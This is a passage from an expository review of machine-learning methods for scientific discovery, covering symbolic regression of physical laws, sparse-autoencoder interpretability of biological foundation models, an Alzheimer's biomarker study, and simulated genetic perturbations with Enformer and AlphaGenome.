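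A formula can extrapolate this well without being causal. When the team withheld the clumps' masses, the search found a similar but less accurate formula (error 0.120) that used their relative speeds instead. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that speed stands in for mass, because a heavier clump pulls matter toward it faster. The second formula looks as lawlike as the first, but it does not show that speeding up a clump would make its surroundings denser.

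### Recovering gravitation

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used a similar method on the actual solar system. Their data gave the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes for 33 years. They trained the network on the first 30 years and checked it on the rest. The network did not receive the bodies' masses. Instead, each body had one adjustable number, which training tuned along with the other parameters.

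The researchers built much of classical mechanics into the network. It computed a force for each pair of bodies, applied it to both in opposite directions (Newton's third law), summed the forces on each body, and divided by the adjustable number to get an acceleration (Newton's second law). That number therefore had to act as a mass. The inputs were only the displacements between bodies, so the solar system's location in space did not affect the output. Random rotations during training taught the network to treat all directions alike.

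The program then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the learned force. The one with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation:

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

The network's mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When the team replaced the learned force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network, whose predictions drifted after several months.

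The task was easier than it sounds because the data came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions using models of gravity that astronomers have fitted to observations. The data were therefore much cleaner than telescope measurements and already followed Newton's law almost exactly. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery was possible only because of the assumptions they built in. They recommend treating the best-scoring formulas as a short list for further experiments.

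### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried the same problem with almost no physics built in. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Vafa and colleagues pretrained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, with an R² above 0.9999 on systems outside its training data.

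They then tested whether the network had organized what it learned around the quantities in Newton's laws. They made 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained the network a little further on each. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar states.

In a more direct test, they trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so it didn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search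 method didn't cause the failure.

That comparison was somewhat unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, and the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so the transformer had little information about the planets' masses. But this can't fully explain the result, because a network that had learned the rest of Newton's law could still have predicted forces proportional to the sun's mass divided by the square of the distance.

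Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason for the failure. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept enough information to predict the next move, which doesn't require knowing the full board.

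### Why the results differ

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the transformer's failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read the coordinates from the network's representation of the bins, they got an R² of 0.86, so the network probably couldn't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

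Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and probed its internal activity. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

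The first network seems to predict as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse and continuing it, and the second as Newton did, by computing a force. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's law needs only the present position and the one before it, so they too used knowledge of the answer. Their task was easier than the one Vafa and colleagues used because every simulated sun had the same mass.

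| Study | Data | Structure built in | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranmer and colleagues | Simulated particles | Messages between pairs, with two or three numbers each | Correct force laws in many cases |
| Lemos and colleagues | Solar system positions | Forces between pairs and Newton's second and third laws | Newton's law of gravitation and the masses |
| Vafa and colleagues | Simulated solar systems | Almost none | A different wrong formula for each sample |
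| Liu and colleagues | Simulated orbits | Continuous coordinates and only two past positions | A readable force, but no formula |

The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore favor the one that doesn't compute the force. But if a passing star pulled a planet off course, its old ellipse would no longer predict its path, while a force law would still apply. A force law implies what would happen under an intervention, and in the study by Lemos and colleagues, much of that causal meaning came from the laws of motion that the researchers had built in.

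### Models that are readable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that in medicine and criminal justice, people should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes afterward. A surrogate that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and any other surrogate is wrong about what the black box does in some cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate.

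The pneumonia model that shows one curve per feature supports Rudin's position, because it made the asthma pattern easy to notice. But the pattern was as misleading in that model as in a network, and to recognize the problem, someone still had to know how hospitals treat asthma.

One objection to Rudin is that readable models may be less accurate. Rudin thinks this is often untrue for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of previous arrests. The objection is stronger for pictures or DNA, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Another objection is that a readable model may limit discovery, because somebody has to choose its form in advance. The dark matter formula extracted from a network was more accurate than the one scientists had designed. Lemos and colleagues also say that searching for a formula directly in their data would have taken far longer.

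In these studies, though, the network was only a step toward a formula that could replace it. Other researchers have also built a readable classifier for Alzheimer's disease from what they found inside a network. Rudin's objection applies less to this use, since nobody has to rely on the black box once the readable model exists.

### Building the hypothesis into the network

Some networks are partly readable by design. *InfluenceNet* (2025) predicts where transcription factors, proteins that help switch genes on or off, attach to short DNA patterns called motifs. With other networks that predict binding, researchers need a lot of computation afterward to work out how motifs affect one another. InfluenceNet learns this directly. For each pair of motifs, it learns a curve showing how one motif affects binding at the other for every distance between them. It predicts binding about as well as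 the leading models.

For the protein Nanog, the curve rises and falls every 10.5 DNA letters, a pattern researchers had already found with an earlier network, BPNet. This distance is one full turn of the DNA helix, so motifs separated by a multiple of it face the same side. Using structural models and simulations of molecular motion, the InfluenceNet researchers propose that Nanog proteins link into chains along that side.

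The curves describe the model exactly, without a surrogate. Binding doesn't change the DNA sequence, so it can't cause the motif. But two motifs may often occur near a third that causes the effect, and the model could then attribute the effect to the wrong motif. The proposed chains are further removed from the data, although they suggest an experiment. Inserting five letters between two Nanog motifs would turn one to the opposite side of the helix and should weaken the cooperation.

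### Starting from mechanisms

Scientists can also begin with mechanistic models, whose equations represent the parts of a system and how they interact. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Anthropic, November 2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, sets out a three-step program in which AI helps constrain, build and interpret scientific models. Constraining a model means using data to narrow down its parameter values, which is difficult because many combinations of values can produce the same measurements.

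*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026), from Macke's laboratory, uses large language models to search for models that explain the data. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a language model to write candidate mechanisms as code and statistical inference to evaluate them against the data. It also selects further experiments to learn more about which mechanisms are right.

A mechanism written this way is already a causal hypothesis, because changing a variable in the code gives a prediction of what would happen if someone changed it in the world. The hypothesis can still be wrong, because statistical inference compares only the candidates the language model proposed. If the true mechanism isn't among them, a false one will rank highest. An experiment can reveal this if its result fits none of the candidates.

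## Reading the features inside a network

A neural network works in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called an activation, which the next layer uses. Researchers can record these activations for any input, but the numbers have no labels, so researchers have to work out what information they contain and how the network uses it.

### Probes

Liu and colleagues used probes to look for forces and ellipses inside their orbit networks. A probe takes four steps:

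1. Run the network on many inputs for which the researchers already know some quantity y, such as the length of a DNA fragment.
2. Record the activation x at one layer for each input.
3. Fit a simple formula, usually a linear one such as w·x + b, that predicts y from x.
4. Test the formula on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

If the formula predicts well, the activation contains the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. For example, an activation might have only two numbers, one for a fragment's length and one for its chemical marks, while the output depends only on the length. A probe would read the marks perfectly, even though changing them would not change the output. The film-review experiment showed that even untrained networks pass along a lot of readable information.

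A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) therefore class probes as tools for confirmation. For discovery, they recommend a method that needs no labels during training.

### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to look for a network's features is to take one number in the activation, called a neuron, and see which inputs raise it. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. The directions would overlap, which can work as long as only a few features are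 active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It converts the activation x into a longer list f, with one coefficient for each internal feature, and then uses f to rebuild x:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both b terms to minimize

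$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The second penalizes the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

A layer with two neurons and three features shows why the penalty matters. Let the features have the directions

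$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The feature vectors a, b and c add up to zero, so the activation b can be written as either b or a + 2b + c. Both versions reconstruct it perfectly, but the coefficients total 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty. If all three features were equally active, the activation would be zero and no autoencoder could recover them.

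The objective doesn't refer to the outside world or to the network's output. The researcher also chooses how many features to look for, so finding many features isn't a discovery in itself.

### What a feature means

An SAE feature starts out as a number in a list, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this for Geneformer and scGPT, two foundation models each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million single cells. For every feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested whether they overlapped with known gene groups more than chance would predict. One feature's top genes included CDK1 and CDC20, both involved in cell division.

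This method can name only what the databases already contain. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) also asked an immunologist to interpret features of scGPT and another network. For each feature, they paired cells that activated it with the most similar cells that didn't. They then replaced the first cell's gene values with the second's, one at a time, to see which genes the feature depended on. The immunologist, who didn't know which items were SAE features and which were single neurons, found the features easier to interpret. But nearly half of the features couldn't be interpreted by either the immunologist or an automatic comparison with databases.

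Language models can write labels too. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested how far to trust these labels for Boltz-1, an open-source network that predicts protein structures. For each of 141 features from one of the network's middle layers, a language model was given four stretches of protein where the feature was active and one where it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right at least half the time for 17 features, compared with a fifth of the time expected from guessing. However, a rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids did slightly better across all trials (36% against 34%), so the test mostly detects features that are associated with one amino acid.

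The language model also described each of the 17 features in a sentence, and Jedryszek and Crook turned the descriptions into predictions. For example, a feature for amino acids that hold a zinc atom should be active unusually often at the zinc-binding sites listed in SwissProt, a curated protein database. They compared only amino acids of the same kind, because otherwise a feature that responds to every histidine could be mistaken for a zinc detector. Of the 16 testable claims about a feature's biological context, 11 held. One feature was active on 9 of the 23 copies of a short motif, His-Arg-Asp, and on no other histidine in the proteins that contain that motif.

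Biologists already knew all of these motifs. If a feature that marks known zinc sites were also active at an unlisted site, that would suggest the database is missing an entry. Jedryszek and Crook say that such claims would need additional evidence, possibly from the laboratory. Beattie and colleagues also found SAE features that match existing knowledge, in their case wing traits that experts already use to tell butterfly subspecies apart. They leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

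Researchers sometimes train several SAEs from different random starting values and trust only the features that recur. In Boltz-1, this filter would have discarded the His-Arg-Asp feature and all four features that matched zinc sites. It mostly kept features that respond to one amino acid almost everywhere it occurs, which are easy to find again but from which biologists learn little.

### Switching a feature off

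Even a correct label describes only when a feature is active. To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers ablate it:

1. Run the network normally and convert one layer's activation into SAE coefficients.
2. Set the coefficient of one feature to zero and convert the list back into an activation.
3. Put the altered activation into the network and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the new output with the original one.

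Kendiukhov ablated 50 well-labeled features in Geneformer. Ablating the median feature changed the output 2.36 times as much for genes that matched the feature's label as for other genes. For the most specific feature, the ratio was 114.5. So the labels often corresponded to what the features did in the network. In scGPT the median ratio was about 1, perhaps because that test used the same placeholder value for every gene's activity.

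Ablating a feature means setting it to zero and measuring how the network's output changes. This is an intervention, do(feature = 0), on the network. Suppose the pneumonia network had an internal feature for asthma. Ablating it would raise the predicted risk of patients with asthma, which would be good evidence that the network uses asthma to lower its predictions. It would not be evidence that asthma protects anyone, because the ablation changes the network, not the patients.

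An ablation can also miss a feature's role. If two features carry the same information, switching off one may have little effect because the other remains, and Kendiukhov switched off only one at a time.

### Alzheimer's disease and DNA fragments

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and Prima Mente, which builds AI models for biology, used probes and an SAE to form a hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the work. Blood contains short pieces of DNA from dead cells. These fragments carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes a cell uses, and earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in these marks.

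Prima Mente trained its foundation model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion units of data, each a DNA letter or a methyl group. The model has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente also trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

Goodfire first trained probes on the activations that the classifier received. The probes predicted methylation and fragment length accurately, but a fragment's position in the genome less accurately. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate which features mattered to the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most. Goodfire found the nine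 features by gradient attribution rather than ablation, so the evidence for their role in the classifier is somewhat indirect.

Goodfire then tested whether fragment length could detect the disease without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It repeatedly resampled the training data and kept the 11 that the selection procedure chose at least 90% of the time. A logistic regression on these 11 numbers made the final prediction. Goodfire built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, and tested all the classifiers on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA.

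| Inputs to the readable classifier | AUROC in the separate cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

AUROC, also called AUC, is the share of pairs (one person with the disease and one without) that a classifier ranks correctly. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean about 122 were ranked correctly. Moving one person from the top of the ranking to the bottom could change the result by about 0.08, so the intervals are very wide. The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But it overlaps considerably with the interval for methylation, so it is less certain that fragment length is the better predictor.

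The OPTIMA cohort differed from the Oxford one in age and in how doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's, and perhaps in how staff collected and sequenced the blood. The test therefore shows that the association between fragment length and Alzheimer's isn't limited to the first 81 people. The classifier was no better than guessing on a Parkinson's dataset (0.51), which suggests that it doesn't simply detect degenerative brain disease in general.

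Neither test can show why the association exists. Suppose both studies had stored patients' blood longer than controls' blood before processing it. If storage affects fragment length, the classifier would pass the test in the second cohort without detecting anything about the disease. Even if the signal is biological, short fragments are more likely to be an effect of the disease than a cause. They could then help diagnose the disease, but changing them would not treat it. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be predictive because of confounders and that only experiments could establish a mechanism. It presents the method as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first.

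The nine features gave a reason to try fragment length before the many other possible signals. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, though, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without examining a network's features.

### Gene networks without gene regulation

Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to find more than 107,000 features in two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT. That total largely reflects the settings, which had the autoencoders look for 4,608 features in each of Geneformer's 18 layers and 2,048 in each of scGPT's 12. Using databases, Kendiukhov labeled 52% of the features in Geneformer and 31% in scGPT with subjects such as cell division, immune signaling and metabolism. Kendiukhov also tested Geneformer's features against experiments.

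Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells from a large published experiment that used a technique called CRISPRi to silence genes one at a time, and compared its features with those for untreated cells. If Geneformer had learned which genes each transcription factor controls, silencing a factor should mainly change the features for that factor's targets. At least one feature changed for 92 of 100 silenced genes. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors with targets in the database.

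This could have happened because the SAEs had learned from a single type of leukemia cell, so Kendiukhov trained new ones that also used immune, kidney and lung cells. At the best layer, 5 of the 48 factors now passed. None of the original three was among them, so chance may explain much of the small success rate. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit is in Geneformer itself.

The test had weaknesses that make this less certain. The database lists only some of each factor's real targets, and a typical silenced gene changed only two or three features, which left few chances for a match. The new SAEs were also the same kind as the old ones, so both could have missed the same information. However, Kendiukhov's earlier study of the networks' attention weights, which control how much one gene affects the processing of another, also found co-expression rather than regulation. Co-expression means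 genes tend to be active in the same cells.

In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced how features affect one another by ablating features at several depths in both networks and recording every feature in later layers that changed substantially. The resulting map has 96,892 arrows, each running from an ablated feature to one that changed. Some chains of arrows look like textbook biology, such as one from DNA damage to the control of cell division. But the arrows can only run from earlier layers to later ones, so their direction comes from how the network is built and need not match the order of events in a cell.

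Each arrow also implies a prediction about genes. If ablating feature A lowers feature B, silencing a gene typical of A should lower the activity of genes typical of B. In a preprint of the same study, Kendiukhov (2026) reported that the predicted direction was correct in 56.4% of cases, slightly more than the 50% that guessing might give.

The published version shows that 50% is the wrong comparison. About 85% of the predictions were decreases, because later features usually depend on earlier ones. In one type of cell, about 59% of the measured changes were decreases too. Even if the predictions had nothing to do with the measurements, the two would agree in

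$$0.85 \times 0.59 + 0.15 \times 0.41 \approx 56\%$$

of cases. The published study repeated the comparison with more gene pairs and calculated this baseline for each type of cell.

| Cells and gene pairs | Correct direction | Expected without any real connection |
|---|---|---|
| Leukemia cells, all pairs | 52.08% | 52.06% |
| Retinal cells, all pairs | 56.40% | 56.05% |
| Leukemia cells, direct targets | 56.05% | 55.16% |
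| Retinal cells, direct targets | 60.27% | 59.24% |

The direct targets are pairs in which other experiments had found the first gene's protein attached to DNA near the second gene. For these pairs, the predictions beat the baseline by about one percentage point, so the networks may have learned a little about regulation, but the improvement is far too small to be useful for choosing experiments. The map was very reproducible. When Kendiukhov repeated the ablations with fewer cells, the strengths of the arrows that appeared in both maps had a correlation of at least 0.97. The map therefore describes the network reliably, even though it is poor at predicting what happens when someone silences a gene.

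The networks' training would explain this, because it rewards them for predicting some of a cell's genes from the others. Suppose gene T switches on gene A, both have the same average and spread, and their correlation is 0.8. For each unit that T is above average, the best linear prediction for A is 0.8 units above average, and vice versa. Silencing T would lower A, but silencing A would not affect T. If a third gene controlled both instead, silencing either would leave the other unchanged. The correlation could be 0.8 in both cases, and the network would get the same reward for the same predictions.

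The real networks do more than store pairwise correlations. In the published study, the correlation between two features' typical genes explained less than 1% of the variation in how strongly one feature affected the other. This is not surprising, because a network can combine hundreds of genes in a prediction. But a complicated pattern in unperturbed cells is still observational. Kendiukhov suggests training such networks on the results of gene-silencing experiments, which would reward them for learning what interventions do.

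### The 2026 debate over readability

All of this work with SAEs assumes that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was mistaken. Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron for cats and cars, and found that the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99% to 100% of them were after changes to the design that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata blames the earlier confusion on flaws in the old design and weak tools for looking at neurons.

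In another experiment, which the Chinese technology site Leiphone describes in *推翻一切！* (2026), Cammarata retrained the network with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. Under superposition, so few neurons would be expected to mix unrelated features. Instead, the ten neurons stayed readable, and each covered a broader category, such as curves at any angle.

Other researchers are doubtful. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay's argument. Cammarata calls the argument a working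 hypothesis. For single-cell networks, the blinded comparison by Claye and colleagues offers some evidence against it, because their immunologist found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons. But one expert looking at a few dozen of each can't settle the matter.

Some of the largest laboratories have become less interested in fully understanding networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking networks into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes research that could make AI systems safer immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because new models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

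Scientists looking for hypotheses may not need a complete account either. Goodfire used nine features from Pleiades to arrive at its hypothesis about fragment length, while most of the network remained unexplained. If Cammarata is right, this kind of search could take less work and become more reliable, because researchers could skip the SAE and the errors it introduces. But even if researchers could read Geneformer perfectly, they would find only what it had learned from cells in which nobody had silenced a gene.

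## Simulated experiments on the model

Researchers can also experiment on a network by editing its input. In a simulated perturbation, they change one part of an input x to get x′, hold the rest fixed, and compute the change in the model's output, f(x′) − f(x). This difference describes the model exactly, but it describes the world only if the same change would have that effect in a real cell or patient.

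### Mutations, deletions and altered pictures

Some networks take a stretch of DNA and predict how active a nearby gene is. The score of a simulated mutation is f(mutant) − f(reference), where the reference is the original sequence. Suppose a protein attaches to the motif TGACTCA and raises a gene's activity. The sequence contains two copies of the motif, and one is nearly enough:

| Sequence | Predicted activity | Score |
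|---|---|---|
| Reference (TGACTCA … TGACTCA) | 10 | |
| First copy broken (TG**T**CTCA … TGACTCA) | 9 | −1 |
| Second copy broken (TGACTCA … TG**T**CTCA) | 9 | −1 |
| Both copies broken | 2 | −8 |

Biologists often scan a sequence by trying every possible single-letter change, which takes 3,000 mutants for 1,000 letters. Such a scan would make both motifs here look unimportant. Trying every pair of changes would reveal this error but take about 4.5 million mutants. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025) instead make 100,000 copies of a sequence, typically with about a tenth of the letters changed at random, and group the copies by attribution scores. In a fruit fly sequence, they found a single-letter change that turned a motif for an activating protein into one for a repressing protein and sharply lowered the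 predicted activity.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) describes simulated gene deletion, in which researchers set one gene's activity to zero in a cell's data and record how the model's predictions for the other genes change. Other networks learn from real experiments that silence or activate genes, and take the identity of the perturbed gene as an input.

A counterfactual image is a picture altered so that a classifier's output changes. The smallest change that does this is often noise that people can't see, so researchers usually train a second network to make changes that look realistic. That network may alter several features at once, as it did with DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays, so to measure the effect of one feature, researchers have to edit that feature alone.

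### Inputs that don't occur in nature

Editing an input can produce one unlike anything in the training data. For example, if x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 agree on every training example, but on the edited input (0, 1) they output 0, 1 and ½. The data can't show which output is right because they contain no case where x₁ and x₂ differ.

Simulated deletions often create cases like this. Silencing a gene in a real cell soon changes the activity of the genes it controls, but the edited data describe a cell where those genes are still at their old levels. A zero is also ambiguous, because single-cell measurements miss many molecules and the gene may be active but undetected. Cells where the gene really is off may be of a different type, so the network may predict what is normal for that type rather than the effect of the deletion.

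Changing one letter of DNA seems much safer. The edited sequence is almost identical to the original, and natural mutations often change only one letter.

### Predicting differences between people

Two groups tested sequence networks using DNA sequences and gene activity measurements from the same people. Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, used data on 421 people and 3,259 genes. They wrote each person's single-letter variants into the reference genome, the standard human sequence, and ran four networks on the resulting sequences. The networks ranked a person's genes by activity fairly well. The best one, Enformer, had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the measurements. But when the networks ranked people by the activity of a single gene, the correlations were centered near zero for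 all four.

For some genes the correlation was strongly negative, meaning that the network predicted high activity for people who had low activity. The sign of the correlation often differed between networks, but its strength was more consistent. Huang and colleagues think the networks often identified the right variants but got the direction of their effects wrong.

Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, found the same problem in brain tissue from 839 people. Enformer predicted expression of the gene DDX11 well, with a correlation of 0.85. A simulated mutation scan showed that it relied on a single variant, which a separate statistical analysis had also identified as the cause. The scan also suggested a mechanism, since the variant extends a motif that represses the gene. But across 6,825 genes the average correlation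 was only 0.01. The correlation was statistically significant for 598 genes, but it was negative for 195 of them, about a third.

The team then used simulated mutations to trace the errors in 256 genes. For most of them, five or fewer variants accounted for the differences between Enformer's predictions. Where Enformer predicted differences in the wrong direction, the effects it assigned to these variants were almost always the opposite of their associations in the measured data. Most of the variants lay outside anything resembling a motif, though one would expect them to lie in motifs if the network had learned a real mechanism.

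Sasse and colleagues suspect the training data are at fault. Enformer learned from a single reference genome, which has only one version of each human gene. It could learn the effect of a DNA letter only by comparing different genes, whose surroundings differ in thousands of ways. If a motif is common near active genes for some unrelated reason, the network may learn that the motif increases activity, and nothing in its training would correct the mistake.

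PrediXcan, a much simpler method that fits a separate linear formula for each gene to data from many people, did better than Enformer. Its predictions correlated significantly with gene activity for 921 of 1,570 genes, compared with 162 for Enformer, and all of its significant correlations were positive. This doesn't show that PrediXcan identifies causes. People inherit neighboring variants together, so a variant with no effect on a gene's activity can still predict it by usually accompanying one that does affect it. A simulated mutation in Enformer changes only one letter, so reading the score as a biological effect requires the stronger claim that this change itself causes the predicted effect, which was false for many genes.

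### What AlphaGenome changed

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA and predicts gene activity along with thousands of other measurements. Kosiorek notes in a keynote abstract, *AlphaGenome* (2026), that it was still trained on only two examples, the human and mouse reference genomes. Even so, it predicts whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity better than earlier networks did. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues tested it on variants that statistical studies had identified as probable causes of differences in gene activity. AlphaGenome's AUC was 0.80, against 0.75 for Borzoi, the best earlier network.

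AlphaGenome's gain over Borzoi is larger for strong predictions. If researchers keep only predictions with scores high enough that 90% get the direction right, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the variants and Borzoi 19%. The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. On one set of 17,675 variants, the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 for their absolute values.

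Simulated mutations helped train AlphaGenome. The developers first trained a group of networks on real measurements, then trained a final network to reproduce their predictions for randomly mutated DNA. Without the mutations, the score for predicting direction fell by 0.06, about as much as AlphaGenome's entire lead over Borzoi. This step added no new measurements, so it can't have provided new facts about what mutations do. It may have smoothed out noise in the first networks' responses, which would fit Huang and colleagues' view that noise caused many of the direction errors.

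Avsec and colleagues also compared AlphaGenome's predictions with the results of real interventions, in which researchers had silenced stretches of DNA to find out which genes they control. AlphaGenome did about as well as a model built for that task, though it underestimated the effects of very distant stretches. They then tested it on a small insertion that activates a cancer gene, TAL1, in some leukemias. AlphaGenome predicted the increase in the gene's activity, and a mutation scan highlighted the motif already known to be responsible, along with a second motif nearby that affects the prediction only when the insertion is present. Nobody knows what the second motif does, but a laboratory could mutate it to find out.

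*AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) tested AlphaGenome on personal genomes, which its developers hadn't done. Across 300 gene-tissue pairs, AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with measured expression in 72% of cases, compared with 45% for Enformer. For one gene in lung tissue, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and 0.82 with AlphaGenome. But simple models fitted to data from individuals did better overall.

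Other researchers have trained networks on the genomes of many people. Li, Luo and Huang (2026), in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, used paired DNA and gene activity from 50 people. For genes in the training data, their best network predicted differences in gene activity between new people about as well as a PrediXcan-style model, with an average correlation of 0.194. For other genes, the correlation stayed close to zero, even with 250 people. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* reports the same contrast. Like PrediXcan, the networks seem to have learned which variants are associated with high activity in particular genes, but little that applies to new genes. However, He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, found that training with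 matched personal genomes made networks better at predicting the effects of variants.

More data would not remove errors that come from the measuring method. Laboratories find out which DNA is accessible to proteins by cutting it with enzymes, but these enzymes prefer certain sequences. Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) found in *ChromBPNet* that networks trained on the exact positions of the cuts learn both the cell's biology and the enzymes' preferences. A simulated mutation could then change the prediction greatly just because it changes where the enzyme cuts. ChromBPNet learns these preferences separately, from inaccessible DNA, and corrects for them.

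### Predicting what happens when a gene is perturbed

In cells, researchers can compare predictions with thousands of real interventions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used an experiment that had activated 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes, in leukemia cells. They trained seven networks, five of them based on foundation models, on all the single genes and half of the pairs. For the other pairs, they compared the networks' predictions with a simple sum:

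$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{control}$$

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after activating A and 7 after activating B, adding the two increases gives a prediction of 8 for activating both. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this formula.

The formula can't predict interactions, where a pair's joint effect differs from the sum of the individual effects, and those may be what a biologist most wants to find. But the networks found interactions no better than a baseline that always predicts the activity of untreated cells, and so implies an interaction wherever the sum predicts a large change. For most genes, three of the networks made the same prediction whichever pair the experimenters had activated.

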